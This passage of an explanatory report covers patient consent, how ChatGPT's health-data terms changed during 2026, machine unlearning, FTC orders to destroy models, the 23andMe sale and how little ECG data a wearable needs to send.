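| Explicit (health data) | Have wearers expressly state their agreement, for example by signing a sentence that names the health data |

The maker must also be able to prove that each wearer consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

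Companies most often strain the requirement that consent be freely given. In July 2026, some users of Samsung's health app saw a switch labelled "Consent to the Use of Health Data for AI Training and Modelling". *Samsung will kill your health data* (Simons, 2026) reports that users who turned it off got a warning that they could no longer sync health data to their Samsung account and that the data would be deleted. Samsung doesn't need to train a model to sync health data. European regulators scrutinize consent that a company demands in exchange for a service that doesn't depend on it, so Samsung would struggle to defend this switch under the GDPR.

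HIPAA uses a signed form called an authorisation. It must describe the information, name who will disclose it and who will receive it, state the purpose and give an expiry date or event. It must also tell patients that they can revoke it in writing, and that HIPAA may no longer protect the information once the recipient has it. A hospital generally can't refuse to treat someone who won't sign, unless the treatment is part of a research study. Neither law requires anyone to check that the patient understood.

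Under either law, a hospital can use a recording in the patient's own care, or report certain diseases to public health authorities, without consent. Research can also go ahead without consent if a US review board waives authorisation, or if European or national law allows it with safeguards. Neither law requires consent for data it treats as de-identified or anonymous.

### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

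Researchers who store samples and records for decades cannot name every future study when a volunteer signs up. With broad consent, the volunteer agrees once to a general area of research, and an ethics committee usually reviews each later project. UK Biobank recruited its volunteers this way. Tiered consent lets people choose which uses to allow, so a customer who buys a health-tracking wristband might share data with universities but not companies. Dynamic consent gives each participant an online account where researchers post new requests and participants can change earlier answers. If the wristband's maker later wanted to study sleep apnoea, it would send its customers a new request.

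Offering patients more consent options doesn't seem to attract more volunteers. In 2017, Saskia Sanderson and colleagues surveyed 13,000 patients at 11 US health systems and randomly gave each of them one of three descriptions of a research database. One description offered tiered consent, and the other two offered broad consent with tighter or looser rules on data sharing. Overall, 66% said they would take part, and the share did not differ between descriptions. But the question was hypothetical, and only about 16% of the people invited replied.

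People make different choices when someone explains their options. In a 2011 trial by Amy McGuire and colleagues, 323 people who were joining genome studies signed one of three consent forms, and 84% initially agreed to have their genetic data published. After staff explained the alternatives, 53% chose publication, 33% chose a database with restricted access and 14% chose no sharing. Part of the change came from people whose first form had not offered restricted access.

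Better consent forms improve understanding less than conversation does. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve understanding. Videos and other multimedia improved it in 3 of 12 trials, rewritten forms in 6 of 15, and longer discussions with staff in 3 of 5. In 2017, Laura Beskow and colleagues tested a simplified form on 1,916 people, who understood it no better than the traditional one. Reviewing the points people had missed and testing them again did raise their scores. A health app could do this with a short quiz, but a company that profits when patients agree has little reason to add one.

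Evidence on dynamic consent comes mostly from projects describing their own experience, such as the CHRIS study in northern Italy, which has used it since 2011. Kristin Solberg Steinsbekk and colleagues warned in 2013 that frequent requests could become routine and shift responsibility for judging research from ethics committees to participants. Dynamic consent suits a long study whose participants care about the results, but it would probably work badly for someone who uses many apps.

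### Do people read and understand the terms?

In 2015, Ali Sunyaev and colleagues looked for the privacy policies of 600 widely used health apps and found only 183. The average policy was 1,755 words long and took about 16 years of schooling to understand. Two-thirds of the policies did not specifically address the app. Policies have since become more common, but in 2021 Gioacchino Tangari and colleagues reported that 28% of nearly 21,000 health apps on Google Play had none. Myers and colleagues found that apps can still collect data before asking for consent.

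A privacy policy protects only people who read it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The network's terms of service let the company share data with employers and required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of the students missed these clauses. A social network is a less sensitive setting than a health app, but a 2023 Pew Research Center survey found similar habits, with 56% of US adults saying they frequently click "agree" without reading.

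Shortening the consent text may not help much. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simpler wording and warning labels on people before asking them about their sexual behaviour. Neither had much effect on what people understood or how much they disclosed.

Many people who say they care about privacy also give data away for very little, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2017 study of 3,108 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that offering free pizza made students more willing to share their friends' email addresses, including students who said they cared about privacy.

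Giving up personal data doesn't prove that a person's stated concern for privacy is false. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards and offered them a swap. Of those who started with an anonymous $10 card, 52% kept it instead of taking a $12 card that would record their purchases. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about 10% swapped it for the anonymous one. Both groups had the same choice, so the card they started with decided much of the result. Whoever sets the default in a health app therefore has a large influence over what its users choose.

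### How ChatGPT's health terms changed in ten months

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's health feature. OpenAI changed its terms three times between January and November 2026.

| Date | Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Does it ask before each use? | Can OpenAI train on chats that use the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | In a separate Health space | No, once the user has connected a source | No |
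| 23 July | In any chat | Yes, unless the user turns the prompts off | No, whatever the user's setting |
| 14 September | In any chat | Not by default for new connections, except before sensitive actions | No, whatever the user's setting |
| 19 November | In any chat | As in September | Yes, depending on the user's setting |

In January, OpenAI kept health chats, files and memories in a separate Health space within ChatGPT. ChatGPT could use a detail from an ordinary chat, such as a recent move, in a health conversation, but it could not use anything from the Health space in ordinary chats. If someone asked a health question elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving to the Health space for the extra protection. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on anything in that space, although it qualified the promise with "by default" in one answer in *What is ChatGPT Health?*

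The July version no longer kept health information separate from other chats, but it left the promise about training in place. When a user asked for a restaurant in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT could now consider a food allergy listed in their medical record. Health conversations could also create memories that affected later chats on other subjects, although OpenAI said it would not create memories directly from the synced records.

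In September, OpenAI changed the default for new users so that ChatGPT uses their records whenever they are relevant and asks permission only before a sensitive step, instead of each time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain that more than 70% of people using the feature had already turned the prompts off. This is a reasonable argument about convenience, but it overlooks the up to 30% who had kept the prompts. The share of users without prompts will also now be a weaker measure of what users want, because most people keep the default setting.

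The November change matters most. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) now allows the company, depending on the user's settings, to improve its models using "conversations that reference Connected Health Accounts data, and content derived from it". OpenAI says the aim is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Under the notice, the company still does not train its foundation models on synced data or use those data to target adverts.

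If a user connects a laboratory account and asks what a blood-sugar result means, ChatGPT's reply will probably repeat the number and mention diabetes. The laboratory file stays out of training, but the conversation containing those details can be used for training. The exclusion still protects records that nobody asks about, which may be most of a long medical history, but it does little for the results that worry a person enough to ask.

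The promise on adverts has narrowed too. In July, OpenAI ruled out using either the records or the chats that drew on them to target adverts. The November notice repeats this only for synced data, and neither permits nor rules out targeting adverts using those chats.

### The default, the notice to users and deletion

OpenAI does not state in the notice whether the training setting is on by default. For consumer accounts it is, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical, self-published article that cites OpenAI's documentation. Users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in their settings or file a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. For business accounts, training is off by default. In September some users complained on a forum that the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects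 opt-outs, and forum complaints are weak evidence of a general fault.

If the health feature follows the ordinary default, someone who connected their records in August and never opened the settings has gone from being firmly excluded to being included. In its notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" email or notify users of material changes, so it is unclear whether existing users were told directly about this one. The notice also gives no start date for the conversations it covers, so it may include chats from the summer, when OpenAI had promised not to use them.

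That date could matter legally. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, a seller of reading products, which had promised not to share customers' data and then rewrote its policy and rented the data out. The agency considered it unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, which OpenAI acknowledges may cover some of this information, agreeing to general terms doesn't count as consent. A court could decide that a setting that is on by default doesn't count either. In Europe it would almost certainly not count as explicit consent, but OpenAI offers the feature only in the United States.

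In release notes published the same day as the change, OpenAI also extended the feature to Android phones, the desktop app and "dots", always-on assistants that can use health data to send reminders (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*).

Disconnecting a source from ChatGPT removes only the synced data, so users who want everything deleted must also delete past conversations that mention the data and any memories that came from them. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* explains that when a parent turns the feature off for a teenager, the synced data are removed but the chats remain. Users can also lock a chat behind a PIN, but this doesn't change whether OpenAI can train on it. Turning off the training setting does not affect data that OpenAI has already used.

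HIPAA doesn't restrict any of this. OpenAI does not sign business associate contracts for the consumer feature and directs hospitals to separate products. In EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group, calls the loss of HIPAA protection "dangerous". OpenAI can update its terms at any time, according to the article, and it did so four months later. However, users can refuse to let OpenAI train on their data and still use the health feature, an option Samsung reportedly did not offer.

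### What rival assistants promise

*AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released competing health products at about the same time. When Anthropic let paying US subscribers connect medical records and wearables to Claude in January 2026, it said it would not train its models on their health data. Its general rule for connected sources resembles OpenAI's new one. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps the source's raw content out of the training data but may include anything the user copies into the conversation.

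Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March as a separate space, similar to OpenAI's original design, and said it would not train on what people put there. Google asks users for separate consent to research, including AI training, but not to improvements it counts as part of running the service.

Amazon's position is different because its assistant began inside One Medical, the clinic chain it owns. One Medical is a health care provider, so HIPAA applies to its patients' records. The law gives patients stronger rights, but it does not rule out training a model to improve the clinics' own care.

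These companies made their promises at launch, and OpenAI's lasted a little over ten months. Anyone who chooses an assistant for its privacy terms has to keep checking whether they have changed.

### Can individual consent carry the load?

Daniel Solove, a US law professor, argued in 2013 that "privacy self-management" is too much for people, who may be able to handle one decision but not hundreds. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every new website would take an American more than 200 hours a year. In 2026, a ChatGPT user would have had to read four sets of terms to follow the health feature alone.

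Even a patient who reads everything cannot agree to a use that nobody has thought of. Someone who let a hospital keep an ECG in 2010 could not have known that software would later find signs of atrial fibrillation in a normal trace, or match that ECG to one with no name attached. Broad consent allows for unknown future uses, but the patient still can't know what they will be.

Consent also doesn't protect people who were never asked. ChatGPT invites users to add their family's medical history, so one person's consent can disclose a mother's breast cancer or a brother's schizophrenia. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum pointed out in 2014 that if a minority of customers let a company train on their data, the company can use the model to infer the same facts about everyone else. For example, a detector trained on other wearers' recordings can still be used on a wearer who refused to share theirs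 for training.

Defenders of consent reply that much of this failure comes from poor design. When Apple began making apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps in 2021, analysts estimated that most users refused. The question was short, it appeared at the right moment, and refusing took one tap. Companies can also design requests to discourage refusal. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice raised agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points. Regulators can forbid that kind of design and still rely on consent.

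A few people who read consent requests closely can also protect those who don't. Most Samsung users will never study a consent switch, but one became news because a single user did. If the law stopped requiring patients' consent, the decision would fall to a company with a commercial interest or an official who may not share patients' priorities. People who care about their data tend to want to be asked, even if they would usually say yes.

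The replies are persuasive for a few large decisions, such as whether a company may train on someone's medical conversations. For these, a plain question with no preselected answer would give people more control than a setting they have to find. The replies do little to address unforeseen uses of the data or the privacy of relatives, which need rules that apply whether or not the patient consents.

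### Duties, bans and shared decisions

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe those people loyalty much as doctors and lawyers owe it to their patients and clients. A wristband maker under this duty could not use a customer's irregular heartbeat to sell them an overpriced insurance policy, even if the customer had ticked a box agreeing to it. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the uses that harm customers. Their criticism is strongest against advertising platforms. A health app that charges its users has less of a conflict, and patients already expect it to behave like a clinician.

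Banning harmful uses is simpler. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, however they got it and whatever the person signed. But it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and lawmakers can only ban harms they foresee. Bans are also hard to enforce when people never learn why an insurer turned them down.

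Other proposals would let a group decide on behalf of its members. In the data trusts that Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019, people would hand their data rights to trustees, who would negotiate with companies and be legally bound to act in the members' interest. Trustees could read the terms that individuals skip and withdraw thousands of people's data at once, which would give them bargaining power that no single patient has. But someone has to pay the trustees, and if they depend on fees from companies that use the data, they may become reluctant to refuse those companies' requests.

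Access committees, already common in medical research, review who wants the data and why, and they can reject projects that volunteers would never hear about. UK Biobank has such a process, but researchers with approved access still put participants' data online, so committees also need to control what happens after approval. They have no authority over data that OpenAI or Samsung collected directly from customers unless a law grants it.

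## Can data be taken back after a model is trained or a company is sold?

Withdrawing consent stops a company from using a patient's data in the future, while erasure removes data the company already holds. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so if a company trained a detector on a patient's heart recordings with valid consent, that training remains lawful after the patient withdraws.

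The wearer can also ask the controller to erase the data, and the controller normally has a month to respond. It must delete the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them, and must pass the request on to companies that received them unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can refuse if another law requires it to keep the records or if deletion would seriously impair scientific research.

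HIPAA gives patients no right to have a hospital delete their records. Revoking an authorisation doesn't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. For consumer apps in the United States, the right to deletion depends mostly on state law.

### Where copies survive

If the wristband's owner deletes their account, copies of a recording may remain in several places:

| Copy | Why it survives | What removes it |
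|---|---|---|
| Backups | The maker keeps them to restore whole systems and rarely edits them | The next scheduled overwrite; Washington State allows up to six months |
| Logs | They record requests and errors, sometimes with pieces of the data | The maker's expiry schedule |
| Suppliers' files | Hosts, analytics companies and research partners hold their own copies | A deletion request that the maker passes on |
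| Derived features | Average beat intervals or risk scores may sit in another database | Tracing each one back to the wearer |
| The hospital's record | The law usually requires the hospital to keep it | The end of the retention period |
| Model parameters | Training mixed the recording's influence with everyone else's | Retraining, or an attempt at unlearning |

As with the European opt-out from research, removing names can make deletion harder, because the maker may be unable to find one wearer's recordings.

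A developer can delete a patient's file in seconds, but removing that patient's influence from a trained neural network is harder because no single parameter corresponds to one patient. This removal is called machine unlearning.

### Retraining one part of a model

The surest method is to train the model again without that person's data, but this is expensive for a large model. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper version that gives the same guarantee. With 1,000 patients, it works like this:

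1. The developer splits the patients into 10 groups of 100 and trains a separate model on each group.
2. For a new patient, all 10 models make a prediction and the software combines them, for example by majority vote.
3. When a patient asks for deletion, the developer removes their data and retrains only the model for their group, which takes about a tenth of the work.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Ten requests that arrive together from random patients would affect 6.5 of the 10 groups on average, so the developer would redo about 65% of the training. Handling ten requests one at a time would take as much computation as training everything again.

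Each model also learns from fewer people. If 1% of patients have a rare rhythm disorder, a group of 100 contains about one of them, which is too few to learn from. Bourtoule's team made deletion 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large and difficult collection of photographs.

To remove a patient's data by retraining only one of 10 models, the developer has to plan before training, so that each model learns from a separate group of patients and all of one patient's recordings stay in the same group. The developer must also keep the other patients' data for retraining, which conflicts with the aim of storing as little data as possible. If all 10 models started from an existing model, data from the patients used to train that model still influences all 10.

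Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that even when deletion is exact, an attacker who can query a model before and after it can sometimes work out whose record the developer removed.

### Editing a finished model

Approximate unlearning changes the parameters of a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by adjusting the parameters to increase the model's error on those records. Researchers then compare the result with a model retrained without those records. The two models should perform about equally well on the deleted records, the remaining records and new patients, and a membership attack should do no better than guessing whether a deleted record was used in training.

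Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, tested four such methods on hospital notes. They trained two medical language models on 30,257 records from a Boston hospital to predict ten common diagnoses, such as heart failure and diabetes. The table shows results for one model after the team tried to remove 64 records from it. Diagnosis scores run from 0 to a perfect 1. The membership score is 0 when the attack does no better than guessing and 1 when it is always right.

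| Version of the model | Diagnosis, deleted records | Diagnosis, new patients | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Retrained without the 64 records | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the other records | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| SCRUB | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The paper seems to swap the labels of the two gradient ascent rows, so this table switches them to match the paper's text and other results. Gradient ascent alone ruined the model. Sharma and colleagues rate SCRUB best, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers on the deleted records while preserving its answers on the rest. Yet the model diagnosed the 64 "forgotten" records better after SCRUB than before, and better than the retrained model did. With so few records, part of that gap could be chance.

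The membership attack scored lower on the original model, which had trained on the 64 records, than on the retrained model, which had not. The attack therefore could not detect the records even before anyone tried to remove them, so a low score afterwards does not show whether the removal worked. The attack was also simple and used no reference models. Given what Knolle and colleagues found, a hospital would need to check unusual patients individually.

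Larger deletions were harder. When the team removed 3% to 5% of the training records, as a hospital might after a data-sharing agreement ends, only SCRUB kept the weaker of the two models close to its retrained version.

A second medical benchmark, *AMNESIA* (2026), contains 70,560 questions about 8,820 patient notes. Half test whether a model can recall facts from the notes, and half test whether it can reason from them. Testing both is useful because a model might stop repeating a diagnosis but still work it out from the patient's medicines.

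Research outside medicine gives more reason to doubt that a model can be made to forget data. At a 2025 conference, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported on language models that had been edited to forget news articles and books. Models edited in ways meant to preserve their general ability still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto a smaller device, the figure rose to 83%, because the edits were so small that rounding erased many of them.

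For now, a more reliable approach for a health app is to retrain its models on a fixed schedule, leaving out the data of everyone who has asked for deletion since the last version. Wearers would have to wait for the next version, but the maker could tell them when it was due.

### Is a trained model personal data?

If a model counts as personal data, the GDPR's right to erasure can apply to it as well as to the files. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights do not extend to the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) took a different view that December, and regulators across the EU are expected to follow it.

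According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training data and the chance of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant. The GDPR's "means reasonably likely" test applies to both. A developer can support its claim of anonymity with records of how it limited the data and tested the model against known attacks.

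A rhythm detector that returns only "normal" or "possible atrial fibrillation" could plausibly pass, at least if its maker keeps the model's parameters private. The clinical language model that Ronaghi and colleagues built would probably fail, because it reproduced passages from patients' notes.

The EDPB also considers what happens when a company trained a model unlawfully:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
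- If another company uses such a model, regulators should ask whether it checked how the developer had obtained the data. A hospital buying a diagnostic model would need to make that check.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect its later use.

The rule on anonymous models could reward a company that trains on patients' data without permission and then makes the model anonymous. Regulators can still fine the company for the training, but the company keeps the product. If the model is not anonymous, regulators can even order the company to erase it.

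The opinion excludes special-category data, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, so it does not settle when a company may train on health data.

First-instance courts have since disagreed, in copyright cases, about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics OpenAI's models had memorised were present in their parameters. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The EU court's 2025 ruling on coded data also raises the possibility that a model is personal data for a developer that still has the patients' records but not for a customer who cannot identify anyone.

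### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have gone further in practice than European ones, although the United States has no general right to erasure. The best-known health case involved Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that WW and Kurbo marketed the app to children as young as eight and collected their information without their parents' permission. In March 2022, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the children's data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

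The order calls these products "affected work product", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The term covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so a small amount of children's data could force the deletion of a model trained mostly on adults' data. An analysis on JD Supra notes that the order exempts material the companies must keep for reasons such as legal obligations. The analysis found no indication of which algorithms, if any, the clause would affect.

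The FTC had ordered similar deletions from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in 2019 and from the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Comparable clauses appear in at least six settlements from 2023 and 2024, including those with the camera maker Ring, the school platform Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, and the antivirus company Avast. None of these four cases involved a model trained on patients' records. In two of the main health-app cases, the orders required GoodRx and BetterHelp to ask advertising companies to delete the data they had received, but did not cover any models those companies had trained.

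One argument for destroying models trained on unlawfully obtained data is that a company that pays a $1.5 million fine but keeps a valuable model may decide that breaking the law was worthwhile. However, other patients may depend on the model. If a heart-rhythm detector learned from 400,000 people and the maker had no permission for 500 of them, switching it off at once could leave wearers without warnings. A regulator could instead set a deadline for retraining the model without those 500 people's data, which would remove the benefit of the unlawful data and keep the service running.

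### The sale of 23andMe

A company's promise to delete data also depends on who owns the company. 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 6.9 million customers. Intruders had used passwords stolen from other websites, and 23andMe had not required a second login step. The company first denied the breach and then blamed customers, according to *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

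Two days before 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, California reminded residents of their right to delete their data. According to the ruling on the company's sale, *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), about 1.9 million people deleted their accounts between the filing and the June hearing. About 13 million customers remained, so roughly one in eight had left in under three months. The others may have been content with the sale, or may not have heard about it.

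23andMe had given customers mixed messages about selling their data. It warned in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a merger or sale of assets could include personal data. In the summaries of some versions, it also promised not to sell individual data without explicit consent, and it repeatedly told customers on its website that they controlled their genetic information. Customers had to tick a box saying they had read the terms, but they could do so without opening the document.

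Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, then won with an offer of $305 million. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. Neil Richards, a law professor whom the US Trustee had appointed to represent customers' privacy interests, recommended asking each customer for separate consent. He could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's own policies.

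Several states require genetic-testing companies to get a person's express consent before transferring their data. In 23andMe's bankruptcy, Judge Brian Walsh rejected the argument that bankruptcy law overrides such restrictions, but he approved a plan in which 23andMe would move its data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The sale avoided the state laws because they regulate transfers of data, not changes in company ownership, and Walsh found that moving the data to the subsidiary did not violate them either.

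Walsh also declined to require consent as an extra condition. He reasoned that customers would deal with the same business and staff under the same privacy policy, and that the condition could make TTAM withdraw. 23andMe could also have reached the same result through a reorganisation plan, which needed no consent but would have cost perhaps $20 million more.

TTAM agreed to several terms:

- Customers can delete their accounts and opt out of research in perpetuity.
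- TTAM will follow privacy laws even where non-profits are exempt.
- It will not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It accepts limits on future mergers and sales.
- Customers get two years of identity-theft monitoring.

State regulators can also inspect the company's records to check that it honours deletion requests (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2025). The sale closed in July 2025 after a federal appeals court refused to pause it. TTAM, now called 23andMe Research Institute, had planned to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days. The institute announced the board on 30 October, about 110 days after the closing (23andMe Research Institute, 2025).

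Deleting a 23andMe account does not erase all of the customer's data. The company discards stored saliva and excludes the person's data from future research, but keeps some records, including one of the deletion request (23andMe's *Requesting account closure*). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its laboratories must keep the customer's age, sex and part of the raw genetic data. A clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *23andMe Privacy Statement* also allows research already under way to keep using a deleted customer's data. Data from an account deleted before the sale may therefore still have contributed to findings and models that TTAM bought.

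The bankruptcy also limited what states could recover for the breach. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled for $18 million because so little money was left, and consumers are due $47 million from a separate class action. Walsh ruled the same month that California could not seek damages from the old company but could pursue other remedies (Insurance Journal, *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026). In October, California agreed to a $6 million settlement that preserves customers' deletion rights and still needed the court's approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

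Customers of a typical health app would have less protection in a sale than 23andMe's customers had when TTAM bought the company. State genetic-privacy laws don't cover heart recordings, and Washington's My Health My Data Act exempts transfers in a merger or bankruptcy if the buyer follows the Act. TTAM accepted its privacy terms in a public case that dozens of attorneys general were watching. A small app maker that sells itself privately doesn't need a judge's approval, and its customers may learn of the new owner from an updated privacy policy.

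## How much patient data has to leave the device?

Thieves, courts and a company's next owner can get only the data the company has kept. A wristband maker can keep less by sending fewer readings to its server, or by running the model on the phone and sending almost none.

### What the law asks for

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold that much and no more. The word "adequate" also rules out holding too little. An app that kept only a daily average heart rate could not check for atrial fibrillation, because an average does not show irregular beats.

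HIPAA has a similar rule, the "minimum necessary" standard. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital must take reasonable steps to limit the patient information it uses, discloses or requests. It must decide which staff need which kinds of information, set standard limits for routine disclosures and review unusual ones individually. If a task needs the entire medical record, the hospital must justify using it in its written policies.

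The exceptions cover much of what the wristband does. The standard does not apply when the patient has signed an authorisation or when a provider requests or receives information for treatment, so a cardiology department can receive every recording its patients make. It does apply when a hospital trains a model to improve its own care, but the hospital may reasonably rely on a contractor's statement of how much data the job requires. The company that wants the data can therefore end up deciding how much is necessary.

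Both laws assume that someone can tell in advance what data a purpose requires. Machine-learning developers often find out only by training a model on many kinds of data, then removing some and measuring how much worse it gets. A 2019 post by the UK regulator, on Wired-Gov as *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems*, describes this process, called feature selection, as going some way towards meeting the principle. But the developer has already collected the data by the time the test shows that some of it is useless.

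According to *AI and GDPR*, from the French regulator CNIL, the data minimisation principle does not forbid large training sets, although developers should generally select and clean the data. A developer of a general-purpose system who cannot list every future use may instead describe the type of system and its main functions.

A maker with a narrower purpose can collect less data by treating training and inference separately. It could ask a limited group of volunteers for detailed recordings, use them to find out how little the finished model needs, and collect only that from customers. The audit checklist *Data minimisation*, from the UK regulator ICO, similarly tells organisations to assess how long they keep information at both stages.

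### From 43 megabytes to 2,880 bytes

The wristband records an ECG only when the wearer touches its frame, but some shirts and patches record one continuously. Suppose the band did too, taking 250 samples a second and storing each in 2 bytes. That makes 500 bytes a second, or 43.2 megabytes (MB) a day. A one-byte rhythm label every 30 seconds comes to 2,880 bytes a day, which is 15,000 times less. The maker has several options in between:

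| What leaves the phone | Size per day | What the maker loses |
|---|---|---|
| ECG at 250 samples a second | 43.2 MB | Nothing |
| ECG at 125 samples a second | 21.6 MB | Fine detail in each heartbeat |
| ECG at 45 samples a second | 7.8 MB | More of that detail |
| A 10-second strip every 10 minutes, at 250 samples a second | 0.72 MB | Most of the day |
| The time between heartbeats, 2 bytes each, at 70 beats a minute | 0.2 MB | The shape of the heartbeat |
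| A label every 30 seconds | 0.003 MB | Any means of checking the label |

The strips would catch only about half of the episodes that last five minutes, since many would start and finish between two strips.

The size of a piece of data is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. The label is the smallest item in the table, but it identifies the disease. The ECG-matching network described earlier recognised patients from 128 numbers (512 bytes) per recording. Sending less data therefore protects patients only if the maker also considers what the remaining data reveal.

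A clinician also needs an ECG to check the label. One 30-second strip takes 15,000 bytes. If the phone sent only the strips that the model flagged, a wearer with one warning in a day would send 1/2,880 of that day's recording.

### Sampling less often

*A novel approach to classification of ECG arrhythmia types with latent ODEs* (Yan, Sampson and Melchior, 2025) tested how lowering the sampling rate affects the classification of heartbeats. The study took ECGs from 47 people, recorded at 360 samples a second, and kept only every fourth or eighth sample. One model condensed each heartbeat into a short list of numbers, and another sorted the beats into five types. The average AUC (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.984 at the full rate to 0.976 at 45 samples a second.

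Accuracy fell more on rare beats than on common ones. It went from 98.0% to 97.7% on normal beats, but from 72.3% to 60.8% on fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal impulse merge. Only 99 of the 13,333 test beats were fusion beats, so the drop amounts to about 11 more mistakes and could partly be chance. Still, an app maker that checked only average accuracy would miss it.

Earlier studies disagree about the best sampling rate. *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023) compared rates between 50 and 500 samples a second and found no overall link with performance. The rate did matter for 10 of the 20 conditions tested, and deep-learning models for atrial fibrillation did best at higher rates. *Electrocardiogram sampling frequency for the optimal performance of complexity analysis* (2024) found that 125 samples a second worked best for identifying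 people with atrial fibrillation from ten-second ECGs taken while their rhythm was normal.

Moderate cuts to the sampling rate may do little harm because some models filter out the fastest parts of the signal. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) describes software that removes most of the signal above 40 cycles a second before analysing a recording. A sampling rate needs to be only a little more than twice the highest frequency of interest, so in principle about 100 samples a second would preserve most of what that model uses.

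In *Atrial fibrillation classification based on the 2D representation of minimal subset ECG*, a 2023 study, ten-second recordings gave better results than five-second ones on almost every measure. Results were best at 300 samples a second, so the extra data in the original 500 didn't help.

### Sending intervals instead of the trace

Atrial fibrillation makes the gaps between heartbeats irregular, so a phone could measure the gaps and discard the ECG trace. Nakano, Okayama and colleagues tested this in *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* (2026) on 117 hospital patients who wore a shirt or belt that records lead I, the signal a wristband captures. Their software turned the gaps into images of how the heart rate varied over 1.5, 3 or 6 minutes. A neural network then sorted the images into atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise.

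On a separate public dataset, the three-minute version was 97.3% accurate and detected 96.9% of the atrial fibrillation. Window length made little difference. The time between beats seems to be nearly enough data for detecting atrial fibrillation alone.

The gaps between heartbeats are not enough to detect related conditions. Nakano and colleagues excluded patients with atrial flutter, in which the heart's upper chambers beat too fast but often regularly, because the gaps do not reveal it in the same way. *Automated Arrhythmia Detection Based on RR Intervals* (2021) notes that the gaps leave out the waveform shapes doctors use for diagnosis, and that methods using the full ECG are generally more accurate.

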